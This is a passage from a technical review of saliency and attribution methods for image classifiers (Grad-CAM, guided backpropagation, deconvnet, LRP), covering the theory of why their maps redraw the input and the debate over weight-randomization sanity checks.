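Viering and colleagues stress that Grad-CAM remains useful for normally trained networks, and nobody would produce an altered network like theirs by accident. But their result shows that Grad-CAM depends on how a network computes its scores, not only on the scores. A saliency map or an occlusion map would not have changed, because the altered network responds to every pixel exactly as before. The attack matters most to people who rely on the maps to check a network that someone else trained.

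### Use in 2025 and 2026

Grad-CAM is still the usual baseline for new methods and a common choice in applied work. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) attributes its popularity in pathology to convenience, since it needs no change to the network and little computation, and pathologists can inspect the maps by eye. The paper also warns that Grad-CAM may highlight background or flaws in the image.

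Some failures are easy to spot once someone compares many maps. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes a network that sorts semiconductor wafer defects into nine classes. Its Grad-CAM maps had almost the same red blob in the upper left corner for every wafer, though any one map might have passed for an explanation.

Grad-CAM did better in a test with a known answer. *Introduction to Computer Vision* trains a network on images with a planted marker that reveals the class. On test images with the marker, the brightest point of the map fell on it 100% of the time with Grad-CAM and 96% with saliency maps. On images without the marker, the brightest point still fell where the marker would have been 92% of the time with Grad-CAM and 56% with saliency maps. The textbook counts this in Grad-CAM's favour because the network still depends on that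 spot, but the highlight could also mislead a user because the image contains nothing relevant there.

Researchers have produced many variants. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on such methods. Most keep the weighted sum of feature maps but choose the weights differently. Grad-CAM++ emphasizes positive gradients, which helps when a photograph contains several objects of the same class. Score-CAM uses no gradients. It masks the photograph with each feature map and uses the resulting class score as that map's weight. Finer-CAM explains the difference between the scores of two similar classes, such as two species of bird. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) keeps part of the gradient's spatial pattern instead of averaging it away, which addresses the fault that Draelos and Carin described.

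A sharper map is not necessarily better. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ on 200 photographs of hands. The Grad-CAM++ maps covered only the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand. When the researchers restored pixels in order of importance, Grad-CAM scored 0.888 and Grad-CAM++ 0.774 (higher is better), so the network apparently used the whole hand.

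Grad-CAM is hardest to adapt to vision transformers, which have replaced convnets in many applications. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Its layers mix information between the tokens, and the classifier usually takes its input from one extra token, the class token. Because there are no convolutional feature maps to weight, a user has to decide which layer to take, which quantity inside it to use in place of the feature maps, and whether to use the gradients of the patch tokens or of the class token.

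Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, counted well over 100 plausible combinations for one standard model. They used many of them to compute maps for one photograph of a terrier. Some maps covered the dog, some covered its surroundings, and some were nearly blank. They also examined 175 papers that had applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Only 26 justified their adaptation or cited work that did, so in most cases a reader can't tell which of the possible maps the paper shows. In 135 of the papers, the maps were only illustrations, which limits the harm but also makes it tempting to pick the best-looking one.

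*Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025) describes taking the patch tokens from the end of the last layer, averaging their gradients to get the weights, and arranging the weighted sums in a grid. This works only if the classifier uses the patch tokens, for example by averaging them. A standard vision transformer classifies from the class token, which the patch tokens can no longer affect after the last layer, so their gradients are zero and the map is blank.

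## Why deconvnet and guided backpropagation images resemble the input

Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation images were sharp but did not help people tell which class was being explained. Later work traced both properties to the backward pass, which reuses so much information about the input image that its output partly reconstructs it.

### What the backward pass takes from the forward pass

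In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) treated the deconvnet and backpropagation as two versions of a "reversed network". Each layer of the classifier has a reverse layer, which receives the signal from the reverse layer above it and sometimes a record of the forward pass. A convolutional layer needs no record, because its reverse step uses only the weights. For max pooling, the record is the switches, and for ReLU, it is a mask of which neurons were on. Mahendran and Vedaldi called these records bottleneck information because they contain much less information than the photograph.

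Three choices define a reversed network: whether it unpools with the switches or puts every value in the centre of its region, whether it applies the ReLU masks, and whether it sets negative backward signals to zero. Mahendran and Vedaldi tried all eight combinations on a photograph of a trilobite. One combination, which they called DeSaliNet, uses the switches, applies the masks and sets negative signals to zero. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) points out that this is the same method as guided backpropagation.

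Discarding negative signals made the largest difference, and the trilobite's edges did not appear without it. The masks sharpened the pictures, and the switches helped only slightly.

They then tested whether the pictures depend on which neuron is chosen. They ran AlexNet on a photograph of a house, kept the switches and masks fixed, and changed only the signal at the start of the backward pass. This signal came from the most active neuron in a layer, a randomly chosen neuron, or a random positive mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The pictures barely differed, especially when the backward pass started from the class scores, where a picture for one class looked much like a picture for a mixture of all 1,000.

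This resemblance to the input weakens the grids of nine deconvnet projections as evidence of what a unit has learned. Zeiler and Fergus chose the photographs by searching for a unit's strongest activations, so even before the deconvnet runs, the photographs show what the unit responds to. Nine projections of dog faces are good evidence that a unit responds to dog faces, but most of that evidence comes from the search. Springenberg and colleagues had already written in 2014 that the deconvnet does not directly show learned features. Activation maximization avoids depending on a photograph by starting from noise and recomputing the switches and masks at every step.

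Mahendran and Vedaldi measured how much of a photograph the records contain by training networks to reconstruct images from a classifier's output together with the switches, the masks or both. With both, the reconstruction error was 15% lower than with the switches alone and 46% lower than with the masks alone. The switches therefore contain more information about the image than the masks do, even though they sharpened the trilobite image less.

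Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the switches and masks to the phase of a Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a strength and a phase, which sets its position. If the strengths are random but the phases are correct, the edges of the image are still recognizable. Similarly, the switches and masks record where filters responded but not how strongly. Although inexact, the analogy makes it less surprising that a backward pass can produce an image of a house from an arbitrary starting signal.

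### The object without its class

The pictures do contain something the network has learned. Mahendran and Vedaldi used them to separate objects from backgrounds in 4,276 ImageNet photographs, with a colour-based program like the one Simonyan and colleagues had used to draw boxes. They also started the program from a fixed blob in the middle of the image, a baseline missing from the earlier work. The table gives the average overlap between the program's results and the outlined objects, as a share of their combined area.

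| Starting point for the program | Overlap, AlexNet | Overlap, VGG |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| DeSaliNet | 55.6% | 56.3% |
| Deconvnet | 48.3% | 48.2% |
| Fixed blob in the middle | 46.3% | 46.3% |

Saliency maps and DeSaliNet clearly beat the blob, but the deconvnet barely did. More than half of the 445 categories in these photographs were not among the 1,000 that the networks had learned. The maps apparently mark whatever the network treats as a foreground object, whether or not it has a class for that object and whichever class score the user selects.

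### A random network that redraws the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained why the backward pass redraws the image. Their argument starts with a network that has learned nothing. It has an input layer, one convolutional layer with ReLUs, and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. All weights are random numbers from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation c. The score of a class is

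S = Σⱼ Σᵢ vᵢⱼ × ReLU(wᵢ · yⱼ)

where yⱼ is the j-th patch of the image, wᵢ is the i-th filter, both written as lists of numbers, and vᵢⱼ is the weight that connects filter i at patch j to the class. A filter "fires" on a patch if wᵢ · yⱼ is positive.

Each method draws a patch by adding up filters, but they choose and weight the filters differently:

- The plain gradient adds the filters that fired, each multiplied by its weight v, which may be positive or negative.
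- Guided backpropagation adds the filters that fired and have a positive v.
- The deconvnet adds all filters with a positive v, whether they fired or not.

An example with a two-pixel patch, (3, 0), and eight filters shows the effect. The filters are chosen so that the cancellation is exact.

| Filter | Filter · patch | Fires? | v for class A | v for class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 6 | yes | 1 | −1 |
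| (2, −1) | 6 | yes | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | yes | −1 | 1 |
| (1, −2) | 3 | yes | 1 | −1 |
| (−2, −1) | −6 | no | 1 | −1 |
| (−2, 1) | −6 | no | −1 | 1 |
| (−1, −2) | −3 | no | 1 | −1 |
| (−1, 2) | −3 | no | −1 | 1 |

For class A, guided backpropagation adds (2, 1) and (1, −2), which gives (3, −1). For class B, it adds (2, −1) and (1, 2), which gives (3, 1). Both results are close to the patch. The gradient is (0, −2) for class A and (0, 2) for class B. It reverses with the class and doesn't resemble the patch. The deconvnet gives (0, −4) for class A and (0, 4) for class B, which don't resemble the patch either.

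A filter fires only if its dot product with the patch is positive, so every filter that fires points partly in the direction of the patch. Adding these filters with positive weights reinforces the component they share, which is the patch. If the weights have both signs, the shared component cancels.

### The average over many filters

With many random filters, the sum approaches its expected value, which Nie and colleagues derived. Suppose we rotate the coordinate axes so that one of them points along the patch y. A random filter of this kind has no preferred direction, so its components along the new axes are still independent, with mean zero and standard deviation c. The filter fires exactly when its component t along the patch is positive. This condition does not affect the other components, which average to zero. If filters that don't fire count as zero, the average component along the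 patch is

∫₀^∞ t × exp(−t²/2c²) / (c√(2π)) dt = c/√(2π)

The average filter is therefore

E[w if w · y > 0, otherwise 0] = c/√(2π) × y/‖y‖

where ‖y‖ is the length of the patch, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Guided backpropagation multiplies each filter by the positive part of v. This also averages c/√(2π) and is independent of the filter, so the expected contribution is c²/(2π) × y/‖y‖. The class has dropped out of the formula.

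For the gradient, v averages zero, so the expected contribution is zero however many filters there are, and only random noise remains. For the deconvnet, v has a positive average, but the filters average zero because those that did not fire cancel those that did, so its picture is also noise.

Dividing by ‖y‖ changes the contrast. Two patches with the same pattern come out equally strong even if one has a tenth of the other's pixel values. Guided backpropagation in this network therefore evens out the differences in strength between regions instead of returning an exact copy of the photograph, so a faint texture can look as prominent as a bold one. Nie and colleagues recover the exact photograph only by assuming that all patches have the same length.

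### Max pooling and the deconvnet

The deconvnet images of Zeiler and Fergus were clearly not noise, although the theory so far predicts that they should be. Nie and colleagues attribute the difference to max pooling. After the ReLU, a filter's output is positive where it fired and zero elsewhere, so the largest value in a pooling region usually comes from a position where the filter fired. When the deconvnet sends the signal back to that position, it selects nearly the same filters as the ReLU mask would, and so behaves like guided backpropagation.

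The substitution is imperfect because a region where the filter never fired still has a switch, and a position where it did fire has none if a neighbour fired more strongly. Nie and colleagues suggest that these mismatches cause the odd textures in deconvnet pictures.

This also explains why the edges in the horse photograph from the stochastic pooling paper vanished when Zeiler and Fergus chose the pooling positions at random. The theory predicts this if the positions were doing the same job as the masks. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, had already noted that the deconvnet seems to get its image-specific information only from pooling, but they did not explain how this produces a recognizable image.

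### Tests on random networks

Nie and colleagues checked the theory on a photograph of a tabby cat. With 256 random filters of 7 by 7 pixels, guided backpropagation produced a recognizable image of the cat, while the gradient and the deconvnet gave noise. After they added max pooling, the deconvnet produced a recognizable image too. In VGG-16, which has 16 layers of weights, with random weights, both methods reproduced the fine detail of the photograph, while the gradient still gave noise.

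Nie and colleagues also replaced the convolutional layer with a fully connected one. The theory predicts much worse pictures, because the number of filters needed grows with the number of weights in each filter. With 4,096 hidden neurons, guided backpropagation gave only noise. When they shrank the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels and increased the number of neurons to 70,000, the picture was still worse than one from a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

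The filters' small size is probably not the only reason. The large fully connected layer has nearly six neurons for each of its 12,288 inputs, while the convolutional layer has 64 filters, less than half the number of weights in each filter (147). But the convolutional filters move 2 pixels at a time, so about 12 patches overlap at every pixel and their errors partly cancel. The two pictures also had different resolutions, and the researchers compared them by eye.

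### Two classes and an adversarial panda

Nie and colleagues measured class sensitivity, the degree to which a map changes with the class being explained. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they chose two class scores at random, computed a map for each score, and measured the distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for saliency maps than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet, both in a trained VGG-16 and in one with random weights.

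The small distances are strong evidence that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet mostly ignore the class. The large distances for saliency maps don't show that those maps highlight the pixels that matter for a class. The random network has not learned any classes, so its maps differ only because they contain different noise.

This may also resolve a disagreement with Mahendran and Vedaldi, who found that even the plain gradient barely changed from one neuron to another. They compared pictures by eye, and two noisy maps with specks around the same object look alike even if none of the specks match. The pixel-by-pixel distance between two such maps would be large.

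In another test, Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda very slightly to fool VGG-16, which then labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The saliency map changed substantially, while the guided backpropagation and deconvnet images stayed almost the same. This is expected of methods that redraw the photograph, since its pixels had hardly changed. The change in the saliency map is weaker evidence that the map depends on the label, because Smilkov and colleagues had seen gradients fluctuate between nearly identical images even when the label stayed the same. An equally small alteration that did not change the label would have been a useful control.

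### What training changes

Nie and colleagues describe guided backpropagation in a trained network as partial image recovery. Trained filters no longer point equally in all directions, so few or none of them fire on some patches, and those patches are missing from the resulting image. For example, if the first layer has mostly edge detectors, a patch of plain sky disappears. The deeper convolutional layers remove more patches. The result resembles the output of a simple edge detector, except that some of the background is missing.

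To find out which layers do the filtering, they loaded trained weights into VGG-16 up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. As they extended the trained weights to more convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared. Once the trained weights reached the last convolutional block, adding the trained fully connected layers made almost no difference.

They also loaded all the trained weights except those of a single layer:

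| Layer with random weights | Guided backpropagation picture |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | Blurry |
| First layer of the third convolutional block | Clean, with much of the background |
| First layer of the fifth convolutional block | Clean, without the background |

The image therefore depends on what the network learned in its convolutional layers, especially the early ones, and hardly at all on the fully connected layers, which combine the features into class scores. This makes guided backpropagation a poor way to find out why a network scored one class above another, though it can still show which parts of a photograph the convolutional filters preserve.

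The explanation for this insensitivity is less rigorous than the theory for random networks. Nie and colleagues compared two neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer and found that their weights had almost the same distribution. They concluded that the modified gradients of all neurons in that layer are nearly the same. The experiments support this conclusion better than the argument does, because two neurons with identical distributions of weights can still respond to different things, depending on which weight belongs to which input.

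### Masks, switches or matrices?

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, has the same weakness. It starts with a class score and divides it among the inputs of each layer according to how much they contributed. A common version counts only positive contributions. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applied LRP to AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They found nearly identical maps for a network's three top classes, and even for ten classes chosen at random from its top 100.

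Gu and colleagues attributed the similarity of the images across classes to the masks and switches. The backward pass can send a signal only through neurons that were active and positions that held the maximum in their pooling region, so it highlights the same pixels whichever class it starts from. To bring out what is specific to a class, they subtracted a map for all the other classes.

The masks and switches can't be the whole explanation, because the plain gradient uses them too, and its values at individual pixels change a great deal with the class. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) rejected Gu's diagnosis and offered a different one for LRP and related methods. In the version of LRP that counts only positive contributions, the backward step through each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. A map comes from multiplying many such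 matrices, and Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the product approaches a rank-one matrix.

A matrix has rank one if all its columns point in the same direction, so its output is always the same pattern multiplied by some number. Repeatedly multiplying a matrix with positive entries by itself brings it closer to rank one. For example, the columns (2, 1) and (1, 2) are 37 degrees apart. Multiplying their matrix by itself gives the columns (5, 4) and (4, 5), which are 13 degrees apart, and one more multiplication gives (14, 13) and (13, 14), which are only 4 degrees apart. Each new column is a sum of the old columns with no negative weights, so it lies between them, and the range of directions narrows at every step. By the time the signal reaches the pixels, the choice of class affects little more than the overall brightness of the map, and rescaling the map for display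 removes that difference.

The proof doesn't cover guided backpropagation or the deconvnet, because both keep the filters' negative weights, and the ReLU they apply to the backward signal means the calculation isn't a product of fixed matrices. Sixt and colleagues say that these methods fail in a different way and cite Nie and colleagues' theory, but their measurements showed a similar outcome. They started the backward pass from pairs of random signals at the top of the network and compared the directions of the two signals as they moved down through the layers. For guided backpropagation, the deconvnet and most of the LRP variants, the directions became almost the same, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (1 means identical).

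DeepLIFT, developed by Shrikumar and colleagues, was the only modified method to pass the tests. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each affect the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT failed like the rest. This is good evidence that a method needs negative signals to stay sensitive to the class, as the two-pixel example also suggests.

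Sixt and colleagues also asked why so few people had noticed the problem. They point out that most ImageNet photographs contain one main object, so a map that always highlights the main object looks right. If a map does look strange, people can easily blame the network.

The backward pass may retain some information about the later layers even when the maps do not show it. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes a map as a summary of many weighted paths from the output to the pixels. The paper measures the distance between two sets of paths, which can distinguish a trained network from a randomized one even when their maps look alike.

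### Maps as information instead of scores

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) propose a single explanation for guided backpropagation, Rectified Gradient and LRP. All three methods remove negative terms from the backward signal. Zheng and colleagues show that this brings the signal closer to the activations of the layer it passes through, and that a close match in one layer leads to a closer match in the layer below. Over many layers, the signal comes to resemble the input image.

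For a network with one hidden layer, they proved a result like that of Nie and colleagues without assuming that the weights follow a bell curve. The weights only need to be equally likely to point in any direction. They tested this on VGG-16. Weights drawn from a ring, which meet this condition, produced images that matched the photograph about as well as those from bell-curve weights, while weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 did much worse. Trained weights also gave a weaker match than random ones, since training makes some directions more common than others.

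Zheng and colleagues also tried to distinguish their explanation from that of Sixt and colleagues. They reasoned that if the product of matrices has converged, no change to the upper layers should affect the map. Replacing those layers' weights with random ones had little effect, but setting most of the weights to zero removed much of the picture. This test is less decisive than it seems, because the theorem of Sixt and colleagues excludes matrices with columns of zeros or columns at right angles to each other, and setting most weights to zero can easily produce both.

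Zheng and colleagues argue that the maps show the information from the photograph that the network used, not each pixel's importance. To test this, they fed guided backpropagation maps back into a network trained on CIFAR-10, as if they were photographs. For some images, the evidence for the network's original decision stayed nearly the same, while for others it changed greatly. The network's original label was more often correct in the first group, so the maps do contain information relevant to its decisions.

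However, these maps are better evidence of what information reaches a network's upper layers than of how those layers use it. A network with random weights produces a map of almost the entire photograph, even though its decision is meaningless, and a trained network produces almost the same map for every class.

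## What happens to the images when the weights are randomized

If a picture shows what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests based on this idea. One replaces the trained weights with random numbers, and the other trains a network on shuffled labels. Both tests compare the resulting maps with those of a normally trained network.

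Nie and colleagues also used random weights that year, but to explain why guided backpropagation redraws the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues wanted a quick check that people could run on any explanation method before relying on it. Every method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that don't affect its output. Many are harmless, but a map that doesn't depend on the weights can't help someone find a fault in them, so Adebayo and colleagues would reject the method for that task.

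Passing the test is therefore necessary for such tasks but not sufficient, because a program that ignores the network and draws new random dots every time would also pass.

### From the top layer down

The main experiment used Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet with a top-5 accuracy of 93.9% on ImageNet. Adebayo and colleagues first randomized the layer that computes the class scores and recomputed the maps. They then randomized the block of layers below it as well, and continued downwards until, after 17 steps, no trained weights remained. In a separate experiment, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others trained. They repeated the tests on small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images.

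They compared the maps by eye and with four measures:

- **Rank correlation of absolute values.** This ranks the pixels in each map by magnitude and correlates the two rankings.
- **Rank correlation with signs.** This is the same calculation, but a pixel that counts against the class ranks below one that counts for it.
- **SSIM**, the structural similarity index, which compares the average, the spread and the pattern of values in small windows of the two maps.
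- **HOG correlation**, which summarizes the edge directions in each part of a map and correlates the summaries.

Identical maps score 1 on all four measures. As a baseline, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and the average scores were within 0.002 of zero.

Two maps can have a rank correlation of 1 when the signs are ignored and −1 when they are kept. This happens, for example, if one map gives four pixels the values 4, −3, 2 and −1 and the other gives them −4, 3, −2 and 1.

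### Which maps changed

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomized. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same, both in the 17-step experiment and when only one layer was randomized. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass the test and the two guided methods fail.

Whether Grad-CAM passed depended on the measure. By SSIM, its maps stayed about as similar as those of the two guided methods, so it would have failed too. Small windows of two different Grad-CAM maps may look so alike because the maps are coarse and smooth.

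With integrated gradients, and with the simpler method of multiplying the gradient by the pixel values, the signs in the maps were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, and the signed rank correlation fell to zero. But the outline of a bird was still visible after several more blocks had been randomized, and the correlation of absolute values stayed high.

The outline comes from multiplying the gradient by the image. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead, the image's structure still dominated the result, especially for digits on a black background. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that, without the multiplication, maps from integrated gradients and DeepLIFT do respond to randomized weights.

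### The comparison with an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The edge detector uses no network or training data, yet its output closely resembled some of the maps. Those from guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar.

The comparison shows that judging maps by eye can mislead. Many of the edges in a photograph belong to the main object, so a map of edges will seem to confirm a viewer's expectation that the network uses the object. The resemblance alone doesn't show that a method fails, because a network might depend on edges.

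Edges can appear even in the plain gradient of an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3 by 3 filter w, a ReLU, and an output that adds up all the responses. The gradient at a pixel is

∂S/∂x(i, j) = Σₖₗ a(i + k, j + l) × w(k, l)

where k and l run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 at positions where the filter fired and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area, the filter fires at all nine neighbouring positions or at none, so the gradient is the same throughout. Near an edge it fires at only some of them, which gives a different value and makes the edge visible.

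### Shuffled labels

For the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they predicted the shuffled labels for more than 95% of these images. The networks could only do this by memorizing, and on new images they did no better than guessing. The researchers give the example of CT scans. If the maps stayed the same after training on randomly assigned diagnoses, they could not have explained how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

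The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more fragmented. The guided backpropagation maps changed too, but their values were still positive over most of the digit. The digit also remained clearly visible in the integrated gradients map, which an analyst could easily have mistaken for a legitimate explanation.

This result is weaker evidence than the one from random weights. A network that memorizes digits still has to tell them apart by their strokes, because the background is black in every image. An accurate map of that network should therefore also highlight the digit.

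### The bug and the corrected result

The 2018 text overstates the result in writing that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps "show no change regardless of model degradation". Sixt and colleagues repeated the test in 2020 and got guided backpropagation maps that looked different from the published ones. They confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps of both guided methods identical when early layers were randomized.

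Earlier experiments by Nie and colleagues also support this, since randomizing only the first convolutional layer blurred their guided backpropagation pictures. The bug also casts doubt on a memorable example in the 2018 paper, which shows a child's bone X-ray with two guided backpropagation maps, one from a network trained to estimate age and one from the same network with all its weights randomized. The two maps are virtually indistinguishable. Guided backpropagation redraws much of the input even in a random network, so some resemblance is expected, but the bug may explain why the maps are so similar.

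Sixt and colleagues randomized VGG-16 and ResNet-50 from the top down and used SSIM to compare the maps before and after randomization on 200 ImageNet photographs. They included the deconvnet, which the 2018 paper had not tested. Maps from the deconvnet, guided backpropagation, Rectified Gradient and most versions of LRP had an SSIM close to 1 even after some of the convolutional layers were randomized, while the gradient and DeepLIFT maps changed.

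For some versions of LRP, randomizing the last layer turned the map into its negative. The researchers counted this as no change, because the pattern was the same.

Another test left the trained weights unchanged and compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The same methods failed, with an SSIM very close to 1 between the two maps, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

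The original conclusion holds only in a narrower form. Deconvnet and guided backpropagation maps depend on the early layers but hardly at all on the later ones. Sixt and colleagues suggest that this may not matter much in some applications. In brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, for instance, local low-level features are enough to predict the disease, and the map has no conflicting evidence to separate.

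### Tasks on which guided backpropagation passes

A map can also stay the same even when the visualization method is not at fault. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. An untrained network responds to the digit because the rest of the image is blank, and a trained one responds to it because it determines the label, so the two maps match and both are reasonable. ImageNet may have a similar problem, since most of its photographs show one centred object.

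They therefore designed tasks for which the right map should look different from that of a random network:

- **Half digits.** They deleted the bottom half of about half the MNIST images and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones.
- **Added shapes.** They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the digit and another to identify the addition, both with 99% accuracy.
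- **Paired photographs.** They placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the same group of five classes, which included espresso, so the network had to disregard the other photograph. It reached about 77% accuracy.

Guided backpropagation passed in all three cases. When the digit and the added shape appeared together, its maps highlighted whichever the network had learned to identify. In the paired photographs, they highlighted the espresso and not the baboon, while maps from a random network highlighted both. Plain gradients did equally well. The evidence is a set of example maps, with no measure of similarity.

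Yona and Greenfeld express the revised test as an average over tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ P(t | x) × [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)]

where S(x; M) is the map of image x for network M, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability that the image comes from task t. A method passes if Λ is clearly different from zero. One task with a large difference can be enough, so the revised test is easy to pass. They accept that nobody should debug a model with maps that don't depend on it, but they suspect that this requirement is too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

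Their results show that guided backpropagation depends on the model, but they don't refute the narrower claim about later layers, because the networks they compared also had different early layers. A network trained to identify digits can learn early filters that barely respond to rectangles, and a guided backpropagation map would show this. A more direct test would be to randomize only the last layer of the espresso network and see whether the baboon reappears.

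Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, infers from this work that a method can fail the test without being generally insensitive to the weights. The failure may only show that the network's architecture produces plausible pictures for some combinations of method and task. This is a fair criticism of the 2018 experiments, but the insensitivity to later layers is better established, because it appeared in two quite different architectures and also when only the class changed.

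### Noise that passes and activations that persist

By 2022, some researchers were using the test to rank methods, assuming that a bigger change is better. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue against this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They started from the finding that guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient when they randomized weights, but better in an occlusion test. For the occlusion test, they blurred the 30 regions that scored highest in each map, one by one. Blurring guided backpropagation's top regions lowered the network's output far more than blurring those of the gradient or integrated gradients.

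Part of the conflict comes from SSIM. For a window in two maps, it is

SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + C₁)/(m₁² + m₂² + C₁) × (2c + C₂)/(v₁ + v₂ + C₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages in the two windows, v₁ and v₂ the variances, c the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ small constants. If the maps are unrelated noise, the expected covariance is zero. With variances of 1 and C₂ = 0.01, for example, the second factor is then 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. Binder and colleagues proved that, for given averages and with no negative covariance, zero covariance gives the lowest expected SSIM. Pure noise therefore looks like an excellent explanation in this test.

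Balduzzi and colleagues had found that raw gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so some of the change in gradient maps may be unrelated to what the network learned. This weakens the evidence in favour of the gradient, but not the evidence against guided backpropagation, whose maps should still have changed.

Another objection is that randomizing from the top down leaves the lower layers trained for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of water, no later layer can respond to it, whatever its weights. Binder and colleagues randomized VGG-16 above its twelfth layer and computed LRP maps for five sets of random weights. The outline of a fish and the contours of the fingers stood out before and after randomization, while the surface of a lake stayed unimportant.

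Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a neuron in the next layer uses random weights to add up two groups with the same number of activations, and those in one group are ten times as strong as those in the other. If the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the theorem of Binder and colleagues implies that the weaker group's contribution matches or exceeds it only about 3% of the time. The chance rises to 25% if there are 100 times as many weak activations as strong ones. An accurate map should therefore keep some of its structure after randomization.

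Tests that randomize a single layer are harder to interpret in residual networks. When Binder and colleagues randomized a layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the new class scores still correlated strongly with the old ones, because a skip connection carries the signal around the random layer. The map should change little if the output does.

These arguments justify some similarity between the maps, but they don't explain why maps for different classes are nearly identical in an unaltered network. Binder and colleagues agree that changing the weights should change the explanation. They recommend using the test only to check for an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

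The maps could also get good occlusion scores without being sensitive to the class. A map that always marks the main object will do well, because blurring that object usually lowers the score of the correct class. Zheng and colleagues likewise conclude that the maps score well on occlusion and change little when the weights are randomized because they resemble the input.

Blurring, like other kinds of occlusion, produces unnatural images. Sara Hooker and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the highest-rated pixels and retraining the network from scratch. According to Sixt and colleagues, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did equally badly in that test, both worse than a random baseline.

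### Revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two changes to the test. Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) averages each method's maps over several slightly altered copies of the image before comparing them, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. Efficient MPRT checks whether a map's entropy, a measure of its complexity, rises when all the weights become random, so it doesn't need a similarity measure.

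Efficient MPRT can't show which layers a map depends on, because it randomizes them all at once. Guided backpropagation might pass the test, because its images show more of the background when the weights are random, which could raise their entropy.

Recent papers still use the original test, but often more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomizes the last three layers of VGG-16 and treats the result as one diagnostic among several. *Playing the Network Backward* uses rank correlation and HOG correlation but omits SSIM because Binder and colleagues objected to it.

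Whether a map passes the randomization test can still depend on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a vision transformer that produces its own map of the important patches. After full randomization, the new map failed by cosine similarity, which was 0.963 with the old map, but the top 10% of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values have high cosine similarity even when their peaks are in different places.

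The result also depends on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies a smoothed form of guided backpropagation to networks that draw boxes around objects, and reports that one of these detectors fails.

SmoothGrad's maps changed clearly in the shuffled-label test of 2018, but the method did less well in *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease. *FedXCrop* randomized a classifier's weights from the top layer down and computed the rank correlation between the old and new maps for 40 images from four apple classes.

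| Layers with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Also the next four blocks | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Also the next four blocks | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* attributes much of the SmoothGrad map to low-level image structure that doesn't depend on what the classifier learned. The photographs did not change, so the steep drop in the third row suggests that trained features in the middle of the network also contribute a great deal. Either way, the map gives little information about the classifier at the top.

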